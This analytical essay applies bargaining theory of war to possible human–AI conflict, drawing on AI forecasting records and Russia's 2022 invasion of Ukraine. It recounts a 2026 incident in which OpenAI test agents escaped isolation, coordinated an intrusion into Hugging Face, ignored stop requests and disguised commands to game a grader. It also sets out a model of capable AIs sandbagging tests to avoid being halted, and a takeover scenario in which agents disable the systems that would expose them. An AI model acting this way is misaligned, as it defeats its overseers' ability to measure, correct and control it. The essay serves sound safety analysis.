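As in Fearon's account, bluffing would stop the two sides from resolving their disagreement by talking, though it would not cause the disagreement. Greater uncertainty need not make bluffs more persuasive, because humans have the same reason to ignore an AI's claims however little they know. But the less humans know, the more a single successful intrusion should change their minds. Uncertainty therefore gives an AI more reason to demonstrate what it can do, unless revealing its methods would harm it too much.

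### Whether an AI trained on human writing would share a human prior

Goldstein claims that AIs and humans would reason differently, but leaves out how current systems learn. Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, including the histories of war, arguments about strategy and descriptions of governments that human analysts use. They would therefore probably start from beliefs closer to ours than any other non-human opponent would.

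But people can read the same books and draw different lessons from them, so shared reading does not guarantee a common prior. What an AI concludes from human writing depends on its design and training, which need not lead it to generalise as people do. Human writing also contains conflicting views, such as Bloch's warning of a long war and the confident predictions of the experts who ignored him. An AI might end up with something like the average opinion of everyone who has written on a subject, while the leaders of the government it faces believe something else.

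There is also very little information on this question. Much of what people have written about wars between humans and machines is fiction. If both sides took their expectations from the same stories, they might be wrong in the same way, which would be fairly safe.

Even if the AI and humans started with the same estimate, later experience would make their estimates diverge. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI's chance of winning equals the success rate of its computer intrusions. The AI and humans both begin as if they had seen 5 successes in 10 attempts. The AI then makes 40 attempts that humans don't know about, and 32 succeed. Humans see only 5 other attempts, of which 2 succeed. The AI now puts its chance at 37/50, or 0.74, and humans put it at 7/15, or about 0.47. The gap of 0.27 is too large for a deal if war would destroy a fifth of the stake.

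Here the two sides share a prior and reason in the same way, but they disagree because the AI has evidence that humans lack. They would agree if humans could see the AI's record and believed it. For an AI trained on human writing, this problem seems more likely than a deep difference in how it thinks. Its estimates about human societies might stay close to ours, because people have written about them at great length. But its estimates of its own abilities would depend on experience that only it has, and the outcome of a conflict would depend heavily on those abilities. Even a common prior might not help much, because humans would need to know that the AI shared it, and writing like a person is weak evidence that an AI judges odds like one.

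### The missing half of the argument

Goldstein's title mentions both sides, but his discussion of information is nearly all about humans misreading AI. Weak tests, hidden reasoning and unpredictable behaviour make AI hard for humans to judge. He treats overconfidence as a human mistake. The other features make the outcome hard for everyone to predict, but he does not say what an AI might get wrong about humans. He does not ask whether an AI could tell how long people would keep working and resisting under attack, or whether rival governments would help each other against it.

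The omission matters because war depends on the gap between the two sides' estimates of the AI's chance of winning. Suppose the true chance is 0.6, humans put it at 0.3, and war would destroy a fifth of the stake. A settlement is then possible only if the gap is no more than 0.2. If the AI knows its true chance, the gap is 0.3 and no deal is possible. If it overrates human resistance and puts its chance at 0.5, the gap is 0.2 and a settlement is possible, even though both sides are wrong. If it underrates human resistance and puts its chance at 0.8, the gap grows to 0.5. Humans make the same mistake in all three cases, so whether there is a war depends on how the AI judges human resistance.

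Goldstein illustrates overestimated chances of victory with the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba by exiles whom the United States supported, and, more tentatively, with the American invasion of Iraq. The United States was far stronger than either opponent and could easily count their tanks, but it misjudged how people in those countries would respond. An AI that was good at comparing weapons and computers could make the same mistake about a much larger population.

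The Debrief quotes Goldstein as saying that conflict becomes rational for AIs once they control enough resources for their chance of success to outweigh the advantage humans have from designing them to be shut down. To know when it had reached that point, an AI would have to estimate how quickly humans would notice an attack, who would order a shutdown and whether the people responsible would obey, and it could learn little about any of this from capability tests.

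### Human-level AI and the ant-hill

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically, and have a human-level degree of power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. He says strategic models are no longer interesting for dramatically stronger systems, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict fall as the difference in power becomes extreme.

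The model still applies at that point, but its predictions become bleak. If an AI were certain to win and war would destroy only 1% of the stake, it would accept no less than 0.99 of it. Humans who understood this would have to agree, and would keep at most 0.01. Humans who wrongly gave themselves a 10% chance of winning would refuse, because they would expect about 0.1 from fighting. A small mistake is then enough to cause a war, although avoiding the war would save humans very little of what was in dispute.

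A person who steps on an ant-hill doesn't need to estimate the ants' chances. An AI could safely be as careless with humans only if it were that far ahead of them, and it would have to judge whether it was before acting. If it overestimated its lead, it would be making the kind of mistake Blainey described. Whether a much smarter AI could make that mistake is a separate question.

The limit does make the problem more interesting, because a system that might lose has real choices to make. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, and that without it an AI faces much more complex trade-offs. Goldstein calls the human-level range a wide middle, but his discussion of power shifts gives reasons to think AI might pass through it quickly.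 He expects capabilities to grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and thinks AI systems might improve themselves. If so, the period his argument covers could be short, and estimates of strength made at its start would soon be out of date.

### When war costs the AI less

Goldstein uses one number for the damage done by war, which leaves out the possibility that the damage falls mostly on one side. Mohseni measures each side's loss separately. The AI's loss is the output it would lose if bargaining failed, divided by what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. If humans could destroy 10 units of output and the AI could produce 100, its loss would be 0.1. If the AI could later produce 500 and humans could still destroy only 10, its loss would be 0.02.

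Mohseni assumes that the losses humans can impose on an AI will grow more slowly than its capability, so that its relative losses from conflict fall. He doesn't prove this, and it could be wrong if, for example, more capable systems depended on a few data centres that were easy to attack. His paper is mainly about whether a peaceful bargain would leave humans better off than before AI, and "conflict" in his model need not mean war. But if his assumption holds, any given disagreement about strength becomes more dangerous.

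In the simple model with separate costs, a deal exists as long as the gap in estimates is no larger than the two costs added together. These figures, chosen only for illustration, show how the limit changes:

| Cost of conflict for the AI | Cost of conflict for humans | Largest gap that still allows a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

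The bottom row matters because Mohseni also assumes that the cost of conflict for humans will rise. If it rises by more than the AI's cost falls, the two sides can disagree more and still reach a deal. The additional deals are worse for humans, who would accept them because they had more to lose, but only if they recognised the danger. Humans who expected to switch the AI off easily would not take the cost of a long fight into account, however high it was. A quick takeover attempt that left most things intact would be closer to the third row, where even a modest disagreement rules out a deal.

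A fall in the AI's cost of conflict would be especially dangerous if human estimates of its strength also lagged behind. Suppose an AI has a 0.4 chance of winning and humans put it at 0.3, with conflict costing the AI 0.1 and humans 0.2. The gap between the two estimates is 0.1, well below the combined cost of 0.3, so a deal is easy. After several upgrades the AI's chance is 0.7, but humans have raised their estimate only to 0.45. The gap of 0.25 would still allow a deal if the AI's cost were 0.1, but not if it had fallen to 0.02, which would reduce the combined cost to 0.22. Mohseni recommends that humans preserve their ability to impose costs on AI, because he thinks it would be their only remaining leverage once AI no longer depended on them. That ability would also allow deals despite larger misjudgments by both sides.

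### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce information failures, Goldstein proposes better tests of AI capabilities, especially those relevant to military conflict, and more research into how AI systems work internally. He also suggests running war games that involve AI systems and designing AIs to analyse data in ways similar to human reasoning. He adds that a society that does not acknowledge that AIs can act as agents may underrate their chances in a war. Most of these measures would correct human estimates of AI. War games might also teach an AI how humans respond to an attack, if the human players behaved as they would in a real one.

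## How well people have judged the strength of AI

Goldstein expects humans to be overconfident about a conflict with AI, and forecasts of AI progress can test part of that claim. Researchers who study past wars often have to guess how confident leaders were beforehand, but when a forecaster writes down the probability that AI will pass a certain test by a certain year, anyone can check it once that year comes.

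### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

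By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's results in tests and competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
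| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A forecaster who gave this a 2.3% chance did not necessarily make a mistake, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of misjudgment. If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates. They were related, because better language models would raise several scores at once. But even if they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four could be no higher than the lowest of the four estimates, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

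The participants underestimated AI but were not cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times more than they did.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at roughly the third percentile of participants. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so their accuracy does not show that extending the trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

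The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risk from AI by 2100 were all close to zero. Someone who underrated AI's progress at mathematics in 2022 may still be right that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In November and December 2025 it asked them about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results.

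The error was smaller than it looks. According to a note on the same post, the set had only 15 problems, so the median forecast was about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier systems had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved only two that no AI had solved before.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast a measure from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds how long a task can be before an AI's success rate falls below a chosen level, such as 80%. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which had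 a horizon of 3.1 hours. That was 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' forecast could still prove roughly right if progress almost stopped. The survey closed on 11 May, so a few people may have answered after seeing the new figure. But the published record had doubled in 18 days, so anyone whose idea of AI was even a month old would have been well behind.

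The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that forecasters have raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040. Panelists rate that impact on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts who answered both times raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. If AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, though none of these forecasts can be checked yet.

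### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other people have expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. The group that wrote it later compared it with events and found that progress had been slower than described. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the expected date of general AI has at times moved later. This shows only that the forecasters changed their minds, because general AI has not arrived and their earlier date may yet prove more accurate. The *AI 2027* group, which had also moved its expected dates later, has since moved them slightly earlier, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

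*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd himself. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

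The record therefore supports a limited version of Goldstein's claim. Most people who made dated forecasts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and skilled general forecasters were further off than people who knew the field. Company leaders and *AI 2027* expected faster progress than occurred. Nearly all of this evidence concerns test scores, and a person could underestimate those without underestimating AI's chance of winning a conflict.

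### What a test score leaves out

As Goldstein notes, nobody can convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Suppose a takeover attempt needed ten separate steps, each as hard as a task on which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. If a single failure ended the attempt, the AI's chance of completing all ten steps would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it could try each step up to three times, with an independent 80% chance on each try, it would complete any one step 99.2% of the time and all ten about 92% of the time. The AI's test score is the same in both cases, but its chance of success depends on whether humans notice a failed try and act on it.

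Tests based on software tasks have no opponent who changes defenses after the first attempt. They also don't measure how many copies of an AI are running, what machines and money those copies can reach, whether people would help them, or how long human societies could function under attack. An AI with high scores could therefore be much weaker than its scores suggest, or one with modest scores more dangerous.

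The measurements are also reaching their limit. METR reported in May 2026 that the same Claude Mythos model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and that METR's current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A system twice as capable might therefore get much the same result. One model can also have a horizon of about 3 hours or at least 16, depending on the success rate required, and nobody knows which rate would matter in a fight.

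Some forecasts now concern harm instead of scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey in which the panel estimated losses from cybercrime and the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. These questions are more directly about AI's power than scores are, but they are harder to learn from, since forecasters can't use a series of small catastrophes to correct their estimates of a large one.

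### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses, and it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. To keep the tests safe, it relied on isolation. The agents were meant to work separately, inside closed virtual computers without open access to the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

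The isolation failed. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them examine the agents' records at its offices.

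The agents divided up the work and gave each other assignments. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop, and a few that recognised the activity as wrong and refused to take part.

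Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the weakness they had to exploit could not be exploited. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. OpenAI's version did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

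OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier what its agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff found similar behaviour in one of the tests, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders of its response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

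Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it publicly on the 16th. OpenAI's own alert came on the 19th, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

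OpenAI knew more about these agents than anyone else but still misjudged them. It was measuring how well single agents could break into software, and was surprised by what hundreds of them did together. Outside investigators were also mistaken. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few agents escaping separately, or several copies started by one agent, and had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers.

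The incident is weaker evidence about what would happen in a real conflict. The agents were not trying to gain power over people. They also lacked the controls that OpenAI applies to its public products. In later tests, those controls made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI says that a monitoring system it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had not thought these tests dangerous enough to monitor with that system.

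Cotra thinks that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She fears that agents could secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, disable the systems that would expose them and draw in newer models, until they control the company's research. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's products. One commenter asked how the agents would take power, and doubted that most methods would be available within six months. Another reader understood her six-month forecast to cover only the first step, in which agents hide inside a company. The argument depends largely on whether humans would keep handing work to AI systems after such a warning.

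OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The term usually refers to a failed or limited hostile act by an AI that alerts humans to the danger, and it fits here if breaking into a company counts as hostile. Since July, OpenAI has tightened its monitoring and delayed some of its training, so the incident has probably made at least one developer underestimate its own systems less. Cotra is less sure that there will be another clear warning, because these agents made little effort to hide from people.

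However, the agents did try to deceive the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the records they examined, agents had disguised some of their commands. If such cheating worked, it would make an AI look better at the test than it was. An AI could also have a reason to look worse than it is.

### Why a capable AI might hide its strength

Mohseni analyses a simple game between humans and an AI that may be highly capable or not, and may be aligned with humans or not. A test shows the AI as capable or weak. A capable AI can do its best on the test or pay some cost to look weak, and the test sometimes catches it hiding. Humans then either halt the AI or let it continue. Every highly capable AI hides if these conditions hold:

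- How capable an AI is has no connection with whether it is aligned.
- Humans would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable.
- Highly capable AIs are not too common.
- The cost of hiding is smaller than the value the AI places on continuing, multiplied by the chance that the test fails to catch it.

If humans let strong-looking AIs continue, no AI would have a reason to hide its strength, so every capable AI would look strong. But humans expect to lose on average from letting all capable AIs continue, so they would halt any AI that looks strong. A capable AI therefore gains by looking weak. This includes aligned AIs, since they also want to continue, so hiding strength does not by itself show that an AI is misaligned.

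Suppose that humans gain 1 from letting a weak AI continue, gain 4 from a capable aligned one and lose 20 from a capable misaligned one. If a quarter of capable AIs are misaligned, letting a capable AI continue gives an average result of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 20 = −2, so humans halt any AI they know to be capable. Suppose also that a fifth of AIs are capable, that they lose little by hiding this, and that a test catches one hider in five. The chance that an AI is capable is 20% before the test and 0.16 / 0.96, or about 17%, after it looks weak on the test. The test barely changes the estimate, but letting the AI continue is still worthwhile because most AIs that look weak are weak.

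With these numbers, hiding works only if highly capable AIs make up no more than about 38% of the total. If they were more common, humans would stop trusting weak results and halt the AIs that produced them too. Capable AIs would then have no reason to hide and would do their best again, which would make weak results trustworthy and bring back the reason to hide. Above that share, the game has no stable outcome in which each side always does the same thing. Mohseni's result therefore applies most clearly while very capable systems are still rare.

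It is uncertain how far this applies to real systems. Mohseni notes that people can already make language models underperform on purpose in capability tests, but an AI that hid its strength without being told to would have to understand what humans would do with its score and care about continuing to run. It might also be wrong about what they would do. The agents in July spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, and an AI might similarly hide its strength from humans who did not intend to halt it, or show its full strength to humans who did.

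An AI that successfully hid its strength would know how strong it was while humans underrated it, which would make a deal less likely. Mohseni recommends that humans not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone, since that rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide. A rule that also rewarded openness or considered evidence of alignment would weaken that motive.

### When humans overrate an AI

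Humans can also overrate an AI, although nobody has collected a comparable record of such cases. In the bargaining model, this mistake makes the deal worse for humans but no harder to reach. Suppose that an AI's true chance of winning is 0.3, and that the harm from fighting would equal 0.1 of the stake for the AI and 0.2 for humans. The AI would accept as little as 0.2 of the stake. Humans who knew the truth would concede at most 0.5, but humans who put the AI's chance at 0.7 would concede up to 0.9. There would be no war, but a weak AI could end up with most of what was in dispute.

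Overestimating how fast an AI will grow stronger is more likely to cause a fight. With the same AI and the same costs, humans who judge its present strength correctly can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from attacking now. If they believe its chance of winning will soon rise to 0.8, they expect it to demand at least 0.7 of the stake later, leaving them 0.3 or less, so they attack. But if its chance would really have risen only to 0.4, the AI would have accepted as little as 0.3 and humans would have conceded up to 0.6. An agreement halfway between would have given humans 0.55 and the AI 0.45. Humans can expect only 0.5 from the war and the AI only 0.2, so the attack makes both sides worse off.

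Mohseni's model of halting has a milder version of the same problem. In the model, humans can stop the development of more capable AI and keep their present terms. They sometimes do so even though a later agreement could have made both sides better off, because the AI has no way to promise them that agreement. If humans would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level. Overestimating those levels can therefore cause an unnecessary halt but never prevent a halt.

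Mohseni also calculated an example in which humans halted needlessly in 65% of the situations considered when the AI did not care about them at all, and in 86% when it was moderately aligned. The moderately aligned AI had given humans better terms at the start, so they had more to protect. Needless halts disappeared when alignment was almost perfect. The percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose.

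OpenAI says that its response to the July incident, which included delaying some training, has been expensive and has slowed its research. That does not make the response a mistake, but it would be hard to find out if it were. People who halt a system because they overrate it never see what it would have done, whereas people who underrate AI find out when the next system does something they thought unlikely.

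## Russia's misjudgment of Ukraine in 2022

In a conflict with humans, an AI would have to judge how long people would hold out and how well they would act together. Russia made a similar judgment about Ukraine before it invaded on 24 February 2022. It had the larger army, had photographed Ukraine from space since at least 2012 and had surveyed public opinion there, but it wrongly expected to win in ten days.

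### The ten-day plan

Much of what outsiders know about Russia's invasion plan comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues reconstruct the plan from captured orders. They call their report testimony because they cannot publish much of their evidence. Two of them, including the Ukrainian general Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, so the report is better evidence of what Russia's orders contained than of how well Ukraine fought.

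Under one tank army's timetable, its troops would be destroying "individual scattered units" of the Ukrainian army by the tenth day. Russia planned to then occupy the country and annex it by August. A press count in December 2021 put the Russian force on the border at 175,000, which the military historian Hew Strachan considers far too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. His assessment appears in the foreword to Cohen and O’Brien's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies of why analysts misread the war.

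Ukraine had about 900,000 reservists on paper, but the Russian planners allowed for only 40,000 extra troops. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the planners' figure was low because they expected Ukraine to fall in ten days, before it could call up the rest.

Russia planned for its army to mainly support the security services after the tenth day, while they ran the occupation. The Federal Security Service (FSB) had lists of Ukrainians to kill, to frighten, to persuade to collaborate, and to count on as willing collaborators. Once Russian forces had murdered the government and captured the parliament, pro-Russian members of parliament would found a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance. Regions that fought on would lose electricity, water and money from the central bank.

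The FSB drew on extensive opinion surveys in which Ukrainians appeared politically apathetic, distrustful of their leaders, worried mainly about the economy and doubtful that the war with Russia would escalate. President Vladimir Putin had gone further in a July 2021 essay, claiming that Ukrainians viewed Russians favourably. But the occupation plan relied more on Ukrainians being indifferent than on their welcoming Russian forces.

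Russia also had many agents in Ukraine. Russian spies had told their superiors that this network would actively support an invasion, according to a 2023 study by Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds quoted in RUSI's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness*. Much of the network did keep supplying information after the invasion, according to another passage of the study in RUSI's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*. But informing in secret is a much smaller step than openly siding with an invading army, and the FSB could not tell from the number of recruits how many would take the larger step. The study draws mainly on interviews with Ukrainian officials and on captured Russian material, as Re: Russia notes.

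Zabrodskyi and colleagues identify four assumptions behind Russia's plan: speed would make the foreign response irrelevant, removing Ukraine's leaders would free pro-Russian Ukrainians to speak up, control of heating, electricity and money would let Russia manage the apathetic majority, and the Russian army would win its battles. If the planners had thought each assumption was 80% likely to hold, independently of the others, they should have put the chance of all four holding at only about 41%. They prepared no alternative in case one failed, and nobody seems to have had the job of challenging the plan. Zabrodskyi and colleagues consider this far more damaging than the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society.

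They also think the plan came closer to working than most people realise. Russia hid its main line of attack so well that its troops outnumbered the Ukrainians north of Kyiv by 12 to 1. But most Russian units got their orders only a day in advance, and many soldiers drove into towns with unloaded weapons. Helicopters landed troops at Hostomel airfield outside Kyiv, but Ukrainian artillery and a mechanised counterattack drove them off. By early April Russia had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

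### What Western governments and analysts expected

Western intelligence agencies saw signs of an attack from late 2021 and made their conclusions public. They correctly predicted the invasion but misjudged what would follow. Two weeks before the invasion, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, according to reports that Cohen and O'Brien cite. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King pressed the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency about a forecast that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. The director answered that the intelligence community had done a great job, and pointed to its prediction of what Russia would do.

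Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 reports, articles and comments on the coming war and found that the recognised experts on Russia's military hardly disagreed. One analyst thought Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes. Only 10 to 20 people dominated the discussion, so the 181 pieces represent far fewer independent judgments.

Almost none of these experts specialised in Ukraine. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that examined a possible war from Ukraine's point of view. Western officers had better information from years of training Ukrainian troops, and some retired officers were among the few who dissented. British trainers sent home reports on the troops they worked with, but officials filed the reports under defence cooperation and did not use them to judge how Ukraine would fight.

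The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replied to Cohen and O'Brien that wars are inherently hard to predict. Bettina Renz judges the analysts more leniently for a similar reason (cited in a note to Strachan's foreword, reprinted in NIPP's *Documentation*, 2024). One wrong forecast is also weak evidence about calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. But Cohen and O'Brien object mainly to the analysts' certainty, and the difficulty of predicting wars makes that certainty harder to excuse.

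### What the estimates left out

Strachan blames a habit of starting from published counts of troops and equipment. These counts leave out will and morale, which much of Ukraine's resistance depended on.

Local initiative was one of the things Russia misjudged about Ukraine. Russian units with outdated maps stopped in towns to ask residents where they were, and soon afterwards Ukrainian artillery would hit them. Ukrainian troops whom the Russians had bypassed attacked the columns without waiting for orders. On the Irpin, a small river near Kyiv, Ukrainians used the dams to raise the water by more than half a metre, which made the river a serious obstacle.

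Volunteers also strengthened Ukraine's defence. Ukraine had a very large number of civilians with military experience because low pay had made soldiers leave the army quickly since 2014, a turnover that had looked like a weakness. In the first week the army formed new battalions from reservists, cadets and the teachers at its military academies. However, Ukraine had unified its Territorial Defence Forces only in January 2022, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues say that they were often an impediment at first because they lacked heavy weapons and a working chain of command.

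Russian planners expected Ukrainian officials to flee or be caught. On the second day of the invasion, Putin publicly urged the Ukrainian army not to resist, and Russian commanders sent personal messages to Ukrainian generals asking them to surrender. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, while Ukraine's security service hunted down the groups Russia had sent to eliminate the leadership. Seeing that the government had stayed probably influenced others who were deciding whether to fight, because people often keep their willingness private until they see what others do.

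Foreign aid depended on Ukraine surviving the initial attack, because no one could send weapons to a state that had already collapsed. Russia's neglect of foreign aid was therefore part of the same misjudgment. If Ukraine's chance of surviving the first month was 50% rather than 10%, Russia was five times as likely to face a mobilised country with foreign suppliers. Western pessimism also made a quick defeat more likely, since it held back aid before the invasion. Jamestown Foundation's *Nine Things Western Analysts Got Wrong About Russia and Its Invasion* adds that this pessimism led Western governments to send only light weapons, suited to guerrilla fighting after a defeat.

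Cohen and O'Brien found that prewar analysts hardly mentioned corruption in the Russian army, although they often gave Ukrainian corruption as a reason Ukraine would collapse. The analysts also mostly ignored Russia's supply system. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* lists supply problems, poor planning and low readiness among the main reasons Russia failed to achieve most of its aims.

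Some of the facts the forecasts missed were easy to count, such as the size of Ukraine's artillery. Zabrodskyi and colleagues credit the fire of two artillery brigades with stopping the attack on Kyiv, and Russia began the war with only about twice as many artillery pieces as Ukraine. Resistance was also uneven. Melitopol and Kherson in the south fell with minimal fighting, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues take the occupation there as proof that a fast invader can control territory without popular support. Explaining the outcome by Ukrainian morale alone would be as one-sided as the forecasts were.

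The opinion surveys may well have been accurate, but they measured what people thought of their own government in peacetime. Resistance depends on what people think of the invader and whether they expect their neighbours to fight. Someone who despises the president can still want a say in choosing the next one. Respondents who thought a wider war unlikely also had little reason to decide what they would do in one. Western analysts also expected weak resistance, based on other facts such as Ukraine's corruption and its many Russian speakers. Some doubted that Ukrainians would even sustain a guerrilla war under occupation.

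### Mutual optimism or one-sided error

Blainey's account requires a disagreement about strength, and he found that both sides usually expected to win. Russia's leaders plainly did, but Ukraine's view is harder to describe. Its officers thought their soldiers were better trained than the Russians, and one Western report just before the invasion called the army's calm confidence "difficult to understand". But they were not planning for an easy victory. They meant to hold out for six weeks in the Donbas, the eastern region where they had fought Russia and its proxies since 2014, while the country mobilised.

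Many people in Kyiv also doubted that Russia would invade. Ukrainian intelligence correctly judged that the Russian force north of Kyiv was too small to take the city, and concluded that it was a diversion. About half of the army's mobile forces therefore stayed in the Donbas. Ukraine nearly lost its capital because it did not expect Russia to attempt an attack that was likely to fail.

Neither government has published its odds, so the numbers in this illustration of the bargaining model are invented. Suppose Russia put its chance of winning at 0.95 and expected a ten-day war with losses worth 0.02 of the stake, while Ukraine put Russia's chance at 0.6 and expected its own losses to be worth 0.3. Russia would then demand at least 0.93 of the stake and Ukraine would concede at most 0.9, so they could not reach a deal. If Russia had expected a long war with losses of 0.3, it would have settled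 for 0.65 without changing its odds. If it had accepted Ukraine's odds but still expected a short war with losses of 0.02, it would have settled for 0.58.

This example counts as mutual optimism even though Ukraine's estimate could be accurate. When an attacker is nearly certain of victory, its opponent needs only modest hopes for the two to disagree. The real case looks closer to this than to a case where both governments expected an easy win, because Russia's error was by far the larger.

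The model probably makes a deal look easier to reach than it was, since Russia wanted to subjugate the Ukrainian state and might not have accepted a share. Russia's deception also left Ukraine little time to offer terms once it knew a full invasion was coming, so the last-minute rethinking that Fey and Ramsay rely on had little chance to happen.

### Fear, ideology and a closing window

A common explanation for Russia's confidence is that officials were afraid to report bad news. Zabrodskyi and colleagues say that the Russian military rewards dishonest reporting, and the 2023 study found that the special services tended to exaggerate their successes and hide weaknesses from their superiors. Yet the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service asked Putin to delay the invasion because they needed more time, according to Starr FM's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* (2023),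 a news report on the same study. Putin refused. The request was unwelcome advice, although asking for more time is not the same as predicting failure.

Secrecy gave Russia the advantage of surprise, but it may have done as much harm as fear did. Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff did not know until days before the invasion that Russia meant to occupy Ukraine, so people who could have found flaws in the plan never saw all of it.

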